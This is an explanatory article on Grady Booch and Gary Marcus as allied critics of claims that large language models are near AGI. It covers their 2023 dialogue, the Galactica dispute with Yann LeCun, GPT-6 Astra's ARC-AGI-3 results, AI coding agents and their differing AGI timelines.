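# Grady Booch and Gary Marcus as allied critics of AGI hype

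## Who are Grady Booch and Gary Marcus, and what have they said together?

Grady Booch, an American software engineer, and Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, publicly dispute the claim that large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are close to human-level general intelligence. They met through Twitter, supported each other there, and in early 2023 published a long written dialogue about when machines might reach that level.

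Booch's field is the design of large programs. According to the IEEE Computer Society (2016), which gave him its Computer Pioneer Award, he originated the term and the practice of object-oriented design. This approach divides a program into units called objects, each of which holds some data and the operations allowed on it. A bank-account object, for instance, would hold its balance and the rules for deposits and withdrawals. In the 1990s Booch, Ivar Jacobson and James Rumbaugh developed the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a common set of diagrams for showing the parts of a program and how they relate. He was chief scientist of Rational Software from its founding in 1981 until IBM bought it in 2003, and then worked at IBM until December 2025.

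Booch also led research on embodied cognition at IBM, as OpenUK's *Grady Booch* notes. This is the idea that a mind depends on having a body with senses, in a physical place. In an example of his given by Stevens Institute of Technology, someone in a tall building asks a stranger where the elevator is, and the stranger only nods in its direction. To follow the nod, a machine would have to see the stranger and know its own location. Booch therefore proposed adding sight, hearing, touch and some means of acting to Watson, IBM's question-answering system. The proposal extended to robots, avatars and even the walls of an operating room, and the Helix Center (2016) in New York held a roundtable on it.

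Marcus came to AI from psychology and neural science. He is an emeritus professor of both at New York University, where he studied how people acquire language. WGBH's *Gary Marcus* lists two companies he founded, Robust.AI and Geometric.AI, which Uber acquired. His books include *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), on the kind of machinery a mind needs, and *Rebooting AI* (2019), written with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. His later *Taming Silicon Valley* covers the industry's conduct as much as its technology. Hoffmann's *Not on the Best Path* quotes a line from it: "We are not on the best path right now, either technically or morally." In *The false glorification of Yann LeCun*, Marcus dates his criticism of neural networks to his first publication, in 1992, and his warnings about language models to 2019.

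### The terms of the argument

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters rather than from written rules. The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge* compares an LLM's training to a fill-the-blank game. The network receives some text and predicts a missing or following word, and the training procedure then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the right word more likely next time. After enough rounds, the network can write fluent prose, but nothing in this first stage checks whether a sentence is true. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions and to reason.

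Scaling means improving such a system with more data, more computing power and more parameters, without changing its basic design. Few people deny that scaling has helped, but Marcus disputes the scaling hypothesis, which Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026) defines as the belief that scaling alone will lead to artificial general intelligence. He prefers neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs. For example, a network might turn a question in English into an equation, which an ordinary algebra program then solves exactly.

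Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the hardest of these terms to define. In the dialogue with Booch, Marcus defines it as any intelligence that is "flexible and general" and at least as resourceful and reliable as a person's. The computer in *Star Trek* would count, whether or not it felt anything. Marcus had used this definition for a proposed bet with Elon Musk, and Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, two of the people who coined the term, had approved it. Booch dislikes the term and says that it is often best used for selling books. He prefers to speak of a spectrum from reasoning and learning through consciousness to sentience and sapience. The two men's disagreement about when AGI will arrive is therefore partly about what the term means.

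### The dialogue of January 2023

Marcus published the exchange, *AGI will not happen in your lifetime*, on his Substack newsletter. It dates from January 2023, judging by its contents. Marcus says he introduced the AGI Debate "just the other day", and he dates his talk at that event to 23 December 2022 in *A very very brief history of AI so far*. In the exchange, he also mentions the error-filled news stories that the technology site CNET had produced with AI, which became a scandal in January.

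A tweet in which Booch put AGI a long way off prompted the dialogue, where he restates the prediction as "AGI will not happen anytime soon". Marcus found this too gloomy. "My own skepticism has limits," he wrote, and he thought AGI might well come before the end of the century. Because the two rarely disagreed, he thought the difference might be instructive and invited Booch to discuss it on the record. Booch agreed at once, and both approved the lightly edited transcript.

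In his introduction, Marcus calls Booch one of his favourite people among those he had met through Twitter. He says they had reposted each other's "cynical tweets" more than a few times and sometimes "tag teamed" against Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. He also mentions a visit to Booch in Maui.

Booch opens his side with a list of what they share:

- The mind is computable, meaning that a machine could in principle do what a mind does.
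- Large language models are "inherently wonky".
- Scale is not enough.
- Hard problems remain in causality, common sense, embodiment and abductive reasoning, which is reasoning from something observed to the explanation that would best account for it.
- The field has made great progress in their lifetimes and stands "on the cusp of something amazing".

He adds a liking for pineapple on pizza and then admits that he may have made that one up. (Marcus confirms it.)

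The list is Booch's, and Marcus never goes through it item by item, but he agrees with most of it elsewhere in the text. His introduction says that neither man believes LLMs are "remotely close" to AGI, and names semantics, reasoning, common sense and theory of mind (the ability to work out what others think and want) as the missing pieces. Later he says he fully agrees with Booch on abduction and common sense. He does not discuss computability directly, but his whole case for optimism is that AGI is now mostly a software problem, which assumes that a program can achieve it. The evidence of agreement is weakest for embodiment. Marcus expects machines to get better at physical reasoning, and mentions what this would do for household robots, but he never says that intelligence needs a body.

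Some of their agreement emerges only as they talk. Both think that language models have drawn too much money and talent away from other ideas. Marcus doubts that AGI will arrive on a single day, and he thinks Booch does too; he expects machines to become gradually more reliable and more general. They also agree that the central difficulty is architecture, the way a system's parts join into a working whole. Booch says that researchers have made remarkable progress on the individual pieces of a mind "but we have not yet found the whole". Marcus closes his longest reply with "architecture is all", though he gives more weight than Booch does to missing ideas and knowledge.

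Both also worried that society was not ready for AGI. Booch writes that if AGI came soon, he would be delighted by the technical achievement but also frightened, because no society is ready to decide what rights such a mind would have or how much power its corporate owner should hold. Marcus answers that ChatGPT was "a dress rehearsal" and that society had not handled it well. He was thinking of plagiarism, malware and fake news sites. He suggests that a better AI, one that people could directly instil with values, might be safer than one whose behaviour depends on whatever was in its training data. Booch agrees but asks whose values they would be.

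Both men called the output of ChatGPT, then about two months old, "bullshit". They dismissed LLMs but not AI research in general. Booch expected "astonishing progress" in machine reasoning and learning over the next few decades, but not AGI. He thought AGI was generations away, while Marcus thought it was decades away, and they bet a pizza on it.

### Galactica and Yann LeCun

Two months before the dialogue, Booch and Marcus had both attacked Galactica, an LLM that Meta released on 15 November 2022. It was trained on scientific papers, textbooks and encyclopedias, and its makers said it could summarise research, solve mathematical problems and write encyclopedia articles. LeCun went further, telling the public that if they typed in a text, Galactica would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". The Algorithmic Bridge, in an otherwise scathing review, reported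 that Galactica beat the best general-purpose models of the day on scientific benchmarks.

Galactica's public demonstration lasted three days. According to a Technology Review report, Galactica invented papers, sometimes under the names of real authors, and wrote about the history of bears in space as readily as about protein complexes. The statistician Andrew Gelman quoted the report at length in *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism of the work*. In *A Few Words About Bullshit*, Marcus collected other people's examples of false science in perfect scientific style and asked whether AI had come to "automatically mixing reality with bullshit". He also asked Galactica about himself and reported that nearly 85% of the results were untrue, including his birthday and education.

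Booch held much the same view, calling Galactica "little more than statistical nonsense at scale" and describing it as amusing, dangerous and unethical. The quotation comes from *Who killed Galactica* (Naik, 2024), a newsletter written nearly two years after the event.

LeCun defended Galactica in the comments under Gelman's post. He wrote that it was a research project and worked like a very good predictive keyboard, suggesting what a scientist might type next. Condemning it because someone had asked it for the benefits of eating crushed glass, he argued, was like banning kitchen knives because people can stab with them. He added that most of the critics had never tried it, and that the team itself took down the demonstration because it was so distraught at the reaction. Gelman replied that a public test is meant for trying odd prompts. Joelle Pineau of Meta later gave a more conciliatory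 account in VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica*. She said that the gap between what people expected and what the research could do had been too big, and that Meta withdrew the demonstration so that it would not mislead people into using it.

In August 2024 LeCun reopened the quarrel on X (formerly Twitter). Naik reports that LeCun blamed three people for killing Galactica: Marcus, Booch and Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. LeCun said the critics had predicted that such models would damage scientific publishing, but that LLMs had, if anything, helped it. This is a fair challenge to their forecast, but it doesn't refute their test results, since Galactica did make up references and get facts about Marcus's life wrong.

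The episode is good evidence that Booch and Marcus thought alike but does little to show that they acted together, since Black, the linguist Emily Bender and the biologist Carl Bergstrom all made similar complaints within days of the release. Still, LeCun evidently saw Booch and Marcus as one camp.

By then LeCun shared many of that camp's technical opinions. In the 2023 dialogue, Marcus already counts him among those who saw that current methods were not enough. In *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*, Marcus lists their common ground on LLMs, hype and the limits of scaling, and hints at a truce. The truce did not last. In November 2025, after the *Wall Street Journal* had presented LeCun as a lone dissenter from the LLM consensus, Marcus published his essay accusing LeCun of taking credit for other people's ideas, including Marcus's. Booch read a draft and texted him a response, which Marcus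 printed in a footnote: "I don’t think you went far enough in your criticism of LeCun." Marcus was complaining about scientific credit, whereas Booch held that LeCun's work had helped Meta make money from outrage and that LeCun had been "tone deaf" to the consequences.

### How much of the alliance is on record

The dialogue is the only substantial text for which both men are responsible. The 2025 text message shows that they were still in touch and reading each other's work, but it was a private remark that Marcus chose to publish. The rest of the record is on social media, and Marcus's own description is the main source for how often they reposted each other or challenged LeCun together.

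Marcus ended the dialogue by telling readers to stay tuned for a sequel, but none seems to have appeared, nor do the two seem to have shared a stage or podcast. Booch was not among the 16 participants whom *Machines that think like humans* lists for the AGI Debate of December 2022, and Marcus was not at the 2016 roundtable on embodied cognition. Francesca Rossi, a colleague of Booch's at IBM, took part in both. They also appeared separately when Marcus spoke about scaling at the Bug Bash conference in 2026 and when Booch joined the podcast Oxide and Friends, where the conversation turned to LLMs as "unreliable narrators".

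Booch and Marcus often sound alike even in their separate statements. Booch's 2025 Bluesky post, "Any sufficiently advanced AI hype is indistinguishable from grift," could easily have appeared in Marcus's newsletter. But they differ in how much they expect from current technology. In December 2025 Marcus called LLMs useful and again described them as a dress rehearsal for AGI. According to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he argued that they were not delivering the revolution their developers had promised and probably never would. Booch is more optimistic about his own profession. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *The third golden age of software engineering*, he discusses why software engineering is entering another golden age thanks to AI.

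## Why does each think large language models fall short of AGI?

Marcus argues from how people think, and Booch from how engineers build large systems, so different evidence would count against each of them. Marcus's argument would be weaker if a neural network could handle situations unlike its training data, and Booch's would be weaker if an AI could design a complex system rather than just fill in its parts.

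### Marcus's case: rare events and abstract rules

A neural network does well in situations that resemble many of its training examples. But the world also has a very large number of situations, known as the long tail, that are each too rare for training data to cover well. More data will cover more of them but never all of them, and Marcus doubts that a network can deal reliably with the rest.

Suppose the owner of a self-driving car summons it across an airfield, where a small jet stands in the way. The car's training data contain millions of cars, pedestrians and traffic cones but no aeroplanes. Its network can respond to the jet only through its likeness to things in the data, so if the space under the wing looks enough like open road, the car drives on. A human driver who has never been near a jet would still brake, because she knows that large solid objects do not give way and that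 a wing can stick out well beyond the wheels beneath it. Most of this knowledge is not specific to jets, so it would also help her avoid a grand piano in the road.

Marcus gives a much simpler case in *The Algebraic Mind*. He trained a small network to copy binary numbers, but showed it only even ones, which end in 0. It then copied other even numbers correctly, but when given 1111 it typically output 1110, because the part of the network responsible for the last digit had only ever been trained to produce 0. A person who sees the same examples will usually guess that the output equals the input. That rule contains a variable, a placeholder that can stand for any number, so it also works for numbers unlike all the examples. Today's LLMs can copy 1111 easily, but Marcus thinks they show the same weakness in subtler ways when a problem is far enough from their training data.

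In the dialogue with Booch, Marcus says that AI lacks new ideas and large databases of knowledge that machines can interpret. He expects AGI to combine deep learning with "explicit knowledge and explicit cognitive models", and he complains that the systems of the day could not even check their output against Wikipedia. He cites Cicero, Meta's program for the board game Diplomacy, as a hopeful example because it combined handcrafted structure with machine learning from text.

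Such combinations have some experimental support. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that searches for short rules that reproduce the examples in a puzzle. It solved 13.33% of the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a test of reasoning, at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with a purely neural system, it scored 31.53% on a competition leaderboard, more than either scored alone. This shows that symbolic methods can help a cheap system, but not whether a much larger network would still need them.

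Marcus observes that networks often fail to learn abstract rules and concludes that designers must supply them. That inference is the weak point in his argument. Researchers in the rival tradition, including LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, think that a network can learn such rules if its training requires them. In their view, the car on the airfield has had the wrong training, and its failure doesn't show a limit of networks in general.

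### Booch's case: parts without a whole

In a December 2024 interview with The Pragmatic Engineer, which Coconote transcribed, Booch defines architecture as the significant design decisions that shape a system, where "significant is measured by cost of change". A robot's designers, for instance, must decide whether one central planner controls the body or several independent modules compete to control it. If they change this later, they may have to rebuild nearly everything else.

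In his 2023 dialogue with Marcus, Booch said a mind would need many parts, including memory, planning, goals, theories of the world and of other people, and metacognition (the ability to think about one's own thinking). He expected interesting progress on all of them within a decade, but wrote that "we still don't know how to architect these parts into a whole". He thought more scale and better hardware would not help, because this is "a problem of architecture".

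Booch's evidence is mainly historical. Researchers have been designing cognitive architectures, which are plans for a whole mind, since Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist of the 1950s. Booch had studied many of them, including Soar, which treats thinking as a search through possible states of a problem, and ACT-R, which divides the mind into modules for such things as memory and vision. He says the designers of each one thought they had made the right decisions, but there was still much more to do. He also points out that biologists have mapped the whole nervous system of a worm without being able to build an artificial one from the map.

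Booch counts his own attempt, Self, among the unfinished ones. He designed it in about 2014 by combining three older ideas. He took the society of mind from Marvin Minsky, in which many simple agents together produce intelligence that none of them has. He took the subsumption architecture from Rodney Brooks, in which higher layers of simple behaviour can override lower ones. He took the strange loop from Douglas Hofstadter, in which a system's representation of itself feeds back into what it does. Booch's team tried Self with NASA on Robonaut 2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station, for chores such as cleaning filters. The project had 35 people at its peak, but IBM dismissed the team when its Watson business was losing money. Self therefore provides little evidence about whether the design could have worked.

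Marcus had suggested that AGI was now "mostly a matter of software". Booch replied, "It's never just a matter of software," and mentioned Elon Musk's self-driving cars, the US Air Force and the American tax authority with its "crushing technical debt", the accumulated problems left by old shortcuts. These are good examples of programs that have to fit machines, institutions and decades-old decisions, but they are weaker analogies for AGI, because a new AI system does not have to keep handling a country's tax records while engineers replace it.

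By late 2024 Booch was calling LLMs "simply the wrong architecture". He contrasted their fairly uniform layers with the brain's many interacting structures, and he took the amount of electricity they use as a sign of bad design. In his view, they also lacked the rich contact with the physical world in which human intelligence developed. But Booch accepts that intelligence may take other forms than ours, so being unlike a brain cannot by itself disqualify an LLM.

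The history of cognitive architectures can also support the opposite conclusion. People designed those systems largely by hand, whereas LLM developers leave most of the internal organisation to training. Seventy years of disappointing designs may mean that a mind is hard to build, or equally that designing one part by part is the wrong approach.

### Where the two arguments meet

Booch and Marcus reason differently, but neither rejects the other's diagnosis. Marcus writes that "architecture is all" and calls the integration of parts "a huge huge unsolved problem". He suspects that LLMs seem to have solved it only because they can talk about so many subjects.

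Booch has endorsed a neurosymbolic approach. In the Coconote transcript, he describes Self as a neurosymbolic system. Asked whether LLMs combined with other tools could get closer to general intelligence, he answers that he has always seen this as a systems engineering problem, which is why he has concentrated on neurosymbolic systems. He also says that "Gary and I" have observed diminishing returns from scale.

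Their remaining difference is one of emphasis, since Marcus treats explicit symbols as the main missing ingredient and Booch treats them as one design decision among many. Joining a perfect symbolic reasoner to an LLM would give Marcus most of what he has asked for, but Booch would still want to know how the combined system chose its goals and what connected it to the physical world.

### GPT-6 Astra and Marcus's claim of vindication

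OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which appeared in September 2026, allowed an unusually direct test of these ideas. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports how the model did on a collection of small turn-based games. Players aren't told the rules or the goal, so they have to find out what each action does by trying it, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games, and an AI's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with human players.

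Astra's best result was 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a different one, the provider adapter. A harness is the program that connects a model to a test, passing it each new position in the game and carrying out its moves. It also determines what the model can remember. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote down. The adapter also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed older material when the record grew long.

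| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), had explained in July why memory mattered so much. After each move, the official harness discarded the reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

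Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses to compare models under equal conditions. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should succeed under those conditions. Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter, which measures what a model can do with the memory its maker designed for it. TNW, in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, rightly objected to a popular comparison between Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, because Sol had used the standard harness. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large jump. This is evidence against the claim that LLMs had reached a limit in 2024, although it does not show that scaling alone produced the improvement.

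The gap between the harnesses gives Booch some support, because it shows that the arrangement around a model matters a great deal. Strands Agents, which makes its own harness, also says that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.16% to 99.95% with its software. But OpenAI's engineers got their improvement by turning on two existing settings. If every problem of joining parts were that easy to solve, building a mind would not take generations.

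Marcus was interested in how Astra played. Its notes described each game in compact, code-like form, including the positions of objects, the rules for their interactions and the order of its planned moves. One plan began "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which recorded changes to two coloured mechanisms. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly built and manipulated symbolic world models, which he had advocated for nearly a decade. He labelled the post very tentative. He wrote that nobody outside OpenAI knew much about how the system worked, and that the key question was how robust the ability would prove.

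Marcus's opponents can cite the same notes as support for their own view. They can agree that intelligent systems use symbols, but they argue that a neural network can learn to use them, as a person learns to use pencil and paper. On that reading, Astra is a neural network that has learned to use a tool, without anyone building a symbolic reasoner into it.

How strongly Astra's result supports Marcus depends on how much he is claiming. It is strong evidence for him if he means only that good reasoning about an unfamiliar world needs explicit symbolic models. But he has usually also argued that designers should combine networks with separate symbolic machinery and stores of knowledge. ARC Prize describes no such machinery in either harness, and says that Astra devised its shorthand as it played. In a third setup, Astra could also run code, and it wrote maze solvers and other small programs.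 Almost anyone would call that combination neurosymbolic, but Astra had reached 99.9% without it. Unless OpenAI reveals a symbolic component inside the model, Marcus seems right about what a good solution contains, but his view of how to obtain one remains unproven.

The long-tail argument holds up less well, at least in its simple form. ARC Prize designed these games to be unfamiliar, yet with the adapter, Astra at maximum effort used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient. Still, the games are closed worlds whose rules never change, and a player can press a button to see what happens. That kind of experimenting isn't possible when a car is approaching a jet. ARC-AGI-3 therefore does not test Marcus's prediction of "loads of problems" with open-ended tasks in the real world.

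Astra also undermines Booch's claim that LLMs are "architecturally incapable of abductive reasoning", which he defined as producing theories from data. He made the claim in Oxide and Friends' *Software Engineering Past, Present, and Future with Grady Booch* (2026), recorded in February. He said that an LLM that knew only the scientific literature up to the mid-1800s would never have discovered cells and viruses, though Robert Hooke had already described cells in 1665. But a player who works out the hidden rules of a game from a series of observations is producing a theory from data. Such theories are tiny compared with the discovery of viruses, so Booch could still be right about science on that scale. He can no longer say that the architecture rules out abduction altogether, unless Astra's undisclosed design differs from that of earlier LLMs in a relevant way.

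### Coding agents and the third golden age

Software offers a more practical, though indirect, test of Booch's views. If an LLM could do the work of a software architect, it might also help design the architecture of a mind, and the main obstacle he sees to AGI would seem smaller.

Booch does not think large language models can reach AGI. In February 2026 he told The Pragmatic Engineer that software engineering was in its third golden age. Programmers worked mainly with algorithms in the first and organised programs around objects in the second. The third began around 2000, well before the current AI boom, as they started to assemble systems from whole libraries and platforms. Each age brought what Booch calls a rise in abstraction, letting programmers ignore more of the detail beneath them. He sees AI coding tools as another such rise, comparable to the arrival of compilers, which translate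 readable programming languages into machine instructions and also made some programmers in the 1950s fear for their jobs.

He uses Claude regularly. For one project, he wanted an interactive diagram of a social network but did not know the software library it required. He asked a coding agent for the simplest possible version, with five points, studied the code, and then requested changes in ordinary English. He said this worked because people had done similar things hundreds of times before.

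The interviewer then raised a forecast by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that software engineering would be automatable within 12 months. Booch called it "utter bullshit". He agreed that AI would speed up some of the work, and he expected job losses in building simple apps and in running the systems that deliver software to users. But he said Amodei misunderstood the profession, because engineers have to balance cost, risk, law, ethics and human needs, and writing code is only one way they do that. He also thought that coding agents mostly automated patterns common in their training data, especially for websites, and that Amodei had a business to promote. In a June interview with the programmer Kent C. Dodds, he was still calling agents unreliable narrators, according to the show notes on brapodd.se.

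Some evidence from large projects fits his view. Microsoft tried GitHub's Copilot coding agent on the core of .NET, a codebase of millions of lines on which many other programs depend. Over ten months the team accepted 535 of the agent's 878 proposed changes, according to a summary by daily.dev. The agent succeeded in 84.7% of cleanup and removal tasks but only 54.5% of those meant to improve performance, and it struggled with architectural judgment. But because the trial began in May 2025, much of it used models well behind those of late 2026.

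The rewriting of Bun is harder for Booch to dismiss. Bun is a large program for running and packaging JavaScript code. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Jarred Sumner (2026), describes moving it from the programming language Zig to Rust, mostly with a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, he ran up to 64 copies of Claude in parallel, which rewrote 535,496 lines in about two days. Each batch of changes went through two adversarial reviews. At first nothing compiled, and Claude spent about 12 more hours fixing some 1,600 errors. The whole job took 11 days, with one engineer supervising, and cost about $165,000. Willison (2026) quotes Sumner as saying that the new version was already live in Anthropic's coding tool.

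Bun's move to Rust shows that Booch drew the boundary too tightly in February. Nobody had moved this program to Rust before, let alone hundreds of times. He could answer that translating code is a familiar kind of task, but if a job of this size counts as repeating a pattern, then so does a good deal of professional programming. He had also said in the 2024 interview that software migrations would plague engineers until the heat death of the universe. He explained that code does not record why its authors made their choices, and that they have often left or died by the time of a migration.

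That difficulty hardly arose here, because Sumner had started Bun and could judge the result. He noticed that the Rust code closely matched the original Zig, so most of the difficult decisions about the program's structure had been made before Claude began. Claude could also check its work against a test suite with a million assertions, each a small automatic check of the program's behaviour. Such a rewrite is close to a verifiable task because the old program provides the right answers. Senior engineers who met in Switzerland in June 2026 said the bottleneck in their work was now verification rather than writing code, according to Thoughtworks' *The Future of Software Engineering* (2026).

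Sumner monitored the agents, read their output for problems and had Claude change the process when something went wrong. He was engineering at a higher level of abstraction, much as Booch had said programmers would. To test whether an AI could take over that role too, someone would have to give it a vague need instead of a finished program and let it decide what to build and for whom. Someone would then have to maintain the result for several years, because the harm from a bad architectural decision appears only when people try to change the software.

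## How far apart are they on when AGI will arrive?

In their January 2023 dialogue, Marcus wrote that AGI would come eventually, "and quite possibly before the end of this century". He asked Booch why researchers could not manage it in the next 75 years. Booch replied that Marcus expected AGI within a few decades, while he himself thought it was "more like a few generations". Booch does expect people to build an artificial mind someday.

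The two forecasts are closer than they sound. If a generation lasts 25 to 30 years, three generations from 2023 would end between 2098 and 2113, and the earliest date falls just within Marcus's 75 years. Booch and Marcus disagree more clearly about the next few decades. Booch did not think researchers could solve the remaining problems in that time, while Marcus thought the right idea might speed up progress a great deal.

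### Evolution, failed predictions and DNA

Booch is a historian of computing as well as an engineer, and he bases much of his argument on the field's past. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, thought analogue machinery might produce artificial intelligence. Newell and Simon hoped to get there with formal logic, and Edward Feigenbaum with knowledge engineering, which means turning experts' knowledge into rules for a computer. By 2023 many of Booch's colleagues expected to get there with more data and graphics processors. Booch says AGI has always seemed just around the corner, and he accused Marcus of making the same mistake of thinking it was close.

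He explains these failures by saying that each step forward reveals "things we did not know we needed to know". Engineers building a kitchen robot, for instance, might spend years teaching it to recognise cups, and only then find that it also has to judge whether a cup is full, hot or about to fall. A list of today's unsolved problems is therefore probably too short. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who says AGI is near, but we can't infer from it how much longer the true list is.

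Booch also appeals to evolution, which he says took about 300 million years to get from the first neurons to the human mind. He saw nothing in the near future of computing that would shorten the remaining work. The appeal to evolution is his weakest argument, because evolution has no goal, makes random changes and needs a generation to test each one, while an engineer can aim at a result and test a new program the same afternoon. The Wright brothers took four years to achieve flight, building on about a century of other people's experiments, whereas animals existed for hundreds of millions of years before any of them flew.

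Marcus replied with an example from biology. In 1944 Oswald Avery found that genes were made of DNA, not protein as most people had thought. James Watson and Francis Crick worked out DNA's structure in 1953, using Rosalind Franklin's data. Biologists soon cracked the genetic code and learned the basics of how genes switch on and off, and in 1983 Kary Mullis invented PCR, a method for copying DNA. Marcus calls this an astonishing amount of progress for just under 40 years, after a wrong idea had held everyone back for a long time. He thinks LLMs may be a similar wrong idea today.

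Which of them the example supports depends on where one starts counting. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, so biologists spent 78 years finding out what genes were made of before the fast period began. Counting from Avery's discovery in 1944 supports Marcus, but counting from Mendel gives 117 years, closer to Booch's few generations. Nobody could have known in 1930 that the key discovery was 14 years away, and AI researchers may be in the same position now.

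Marcus gave some reasons to think AI would move faster than biology did. Computers let researchers test ideas quickly, and good ideas spread fast. The transformer, the design behind today's LLMs, dates from 2017 and was widely used by 2023. Software also doesn't need a factory. Even if AGI required a new kind of chip, he thought this might take 30 years rather than 100.

### Seven discoveries

Marcus then calculated that if AGI needs seven more discoveries and researchers make one every decade, it will take 70 years, which is within his limit of 75. A small change to either assumption would push the total past that limit. An eighth discovery would bring it to 80 years, and a rate of one discovery every eleven and a half years would also bring it to about 80. At one every 15 years, seven discoveries would take 105 years.

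| Discoveries needed | One every 5 years | One every 10 years | One every 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 years | 30 years | 45 years |
| 7 | 35 years | 70 years | 105 years |
| 14 | 70 years | 140 years | 210 years |

Neither man knew which row or column was right. Marcus offered the seven only as an "if", and had already said that nobody can tell how many important ideas are missing or when they will come. When he asked Booch how many discoveries remained and how long they would take, Booch called it "the right question" but gave no number, saying that if he had a complete answer he would be building AGI.

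The calculation can, however, include Booch's point about unforeseen problems. Suppose every second discovery shows that one more is needed. The original seven then lead to three or four more, those lead to another one or two, and the total approaches 14. At one per decade, that is 140 years. If every discovery revealed another, the work would never end. But the calculation also assumes that discoveries come one after another, and several groups could make them at the same time. The method can therefore produce nearly any date, and we can't determine which figures to use from DNA or evolution.

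### What would count as AGI?

The gap exists partly because the two men define the goal differently. Marcus wants a machine as flexible, resourceful and reliable as a person. Booch's spectrum goes further, moving from reasoning and learning to consciousness, then to sentience and sapience. For Booch, a conscious machine would need long- and short-term memory and theories of the world, of others and of itself. His complete "synthetic mind" also needs some mechanism for subjective experience.

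Marcus noticed the difference and asked whether Booch meant that AGI had to be sentient. He objected that there are no clear criteria for sentience and that flexibility does not depend on it. Booch did not really answer. He said they were probably "in almost perfect alignment" about the future and only seemed to disagree because their words were imprecise.

He may well be right, because Booch expected the next few decades to bring better common sense, some abductive and physical reasoning, much lower energy use, and even AIs with "some sense of self". A machine with all of these would come close to Marcus's definition. If Booch's few generations refer to the whole spectrum, he and Marcus could both be right about the same machine.

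But Booch also likes a definition that doesn't involve feeling. Shane Legg, who had approved Marcus's definition of AGI, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their mathematical version adds up an agent's performance in every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. Booch thought that AI had a long way to go even by this standard. A program could learn many video games, he said, but it could not use those skills to operate a shipyard crane, go shopping in New York or cook in a kitchen it had never seen. Marcus accepted these examples as a fair description of what they were waiting for, so at least some of the disagreement about timing is real.

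### The claims of September 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, left it to others to decide whether the model was AGI, but added, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (Reece, *Reaching AGI*, 2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI.

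Marcus rejected Brockman's claim on the day of the release. He called Astra impressive but said success in ARC-AGI-3's puzzle games was not proof of AGI. He expected Astra, like other recent models, to do best where a computer can check the answer. He answered Huang by pointing to a list of ten tasks that he and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage had agreed on in 2024.

Other people who have thought about AGI for years also disagree about whether it is here. Musser interviewed several of them for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived with the first LLMs, since people could ask them to do almost anything. He treats generality and skill as separate, so he counts early LLMs as general even though they weren't very good, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Ben Goertzel, who also approved Marcus's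 definition, had been using Astra. He found that it worked faster than he did, but that it did nothing he couldn't do himself and lacked a creative spark.

Marcus's definition requires both generality and reliability, and Agüera y Arcas's argument satisfies only the first. In December 2026, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*, Marcus told the GITEX technology summit in Dubai that current systems still lacked reliability and deep understanding. His number one prediction was that nobody would reach AGI in 2027. This is a much smaller claim than the one he made in 2023, because it doesn't rule out AGI in 2028 or any later year.

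Booch does not seem to have said publicly in 2025 or 2026 when AGI will arrive. He dismissed Amodei's 12-month forecast, but that forecast was about automating software engineering, which could happen with or without AGI. Whether he would still say "a few generations" is unknown.

### How fast is AI improving?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their progress by their time horizon. It times skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to a model. Models usually succeed less often as tasks get longer, so METR can estimate the time horizon as the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines that length as the time human experts need, not the time the model takes. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in ten minutes, or fail at it.

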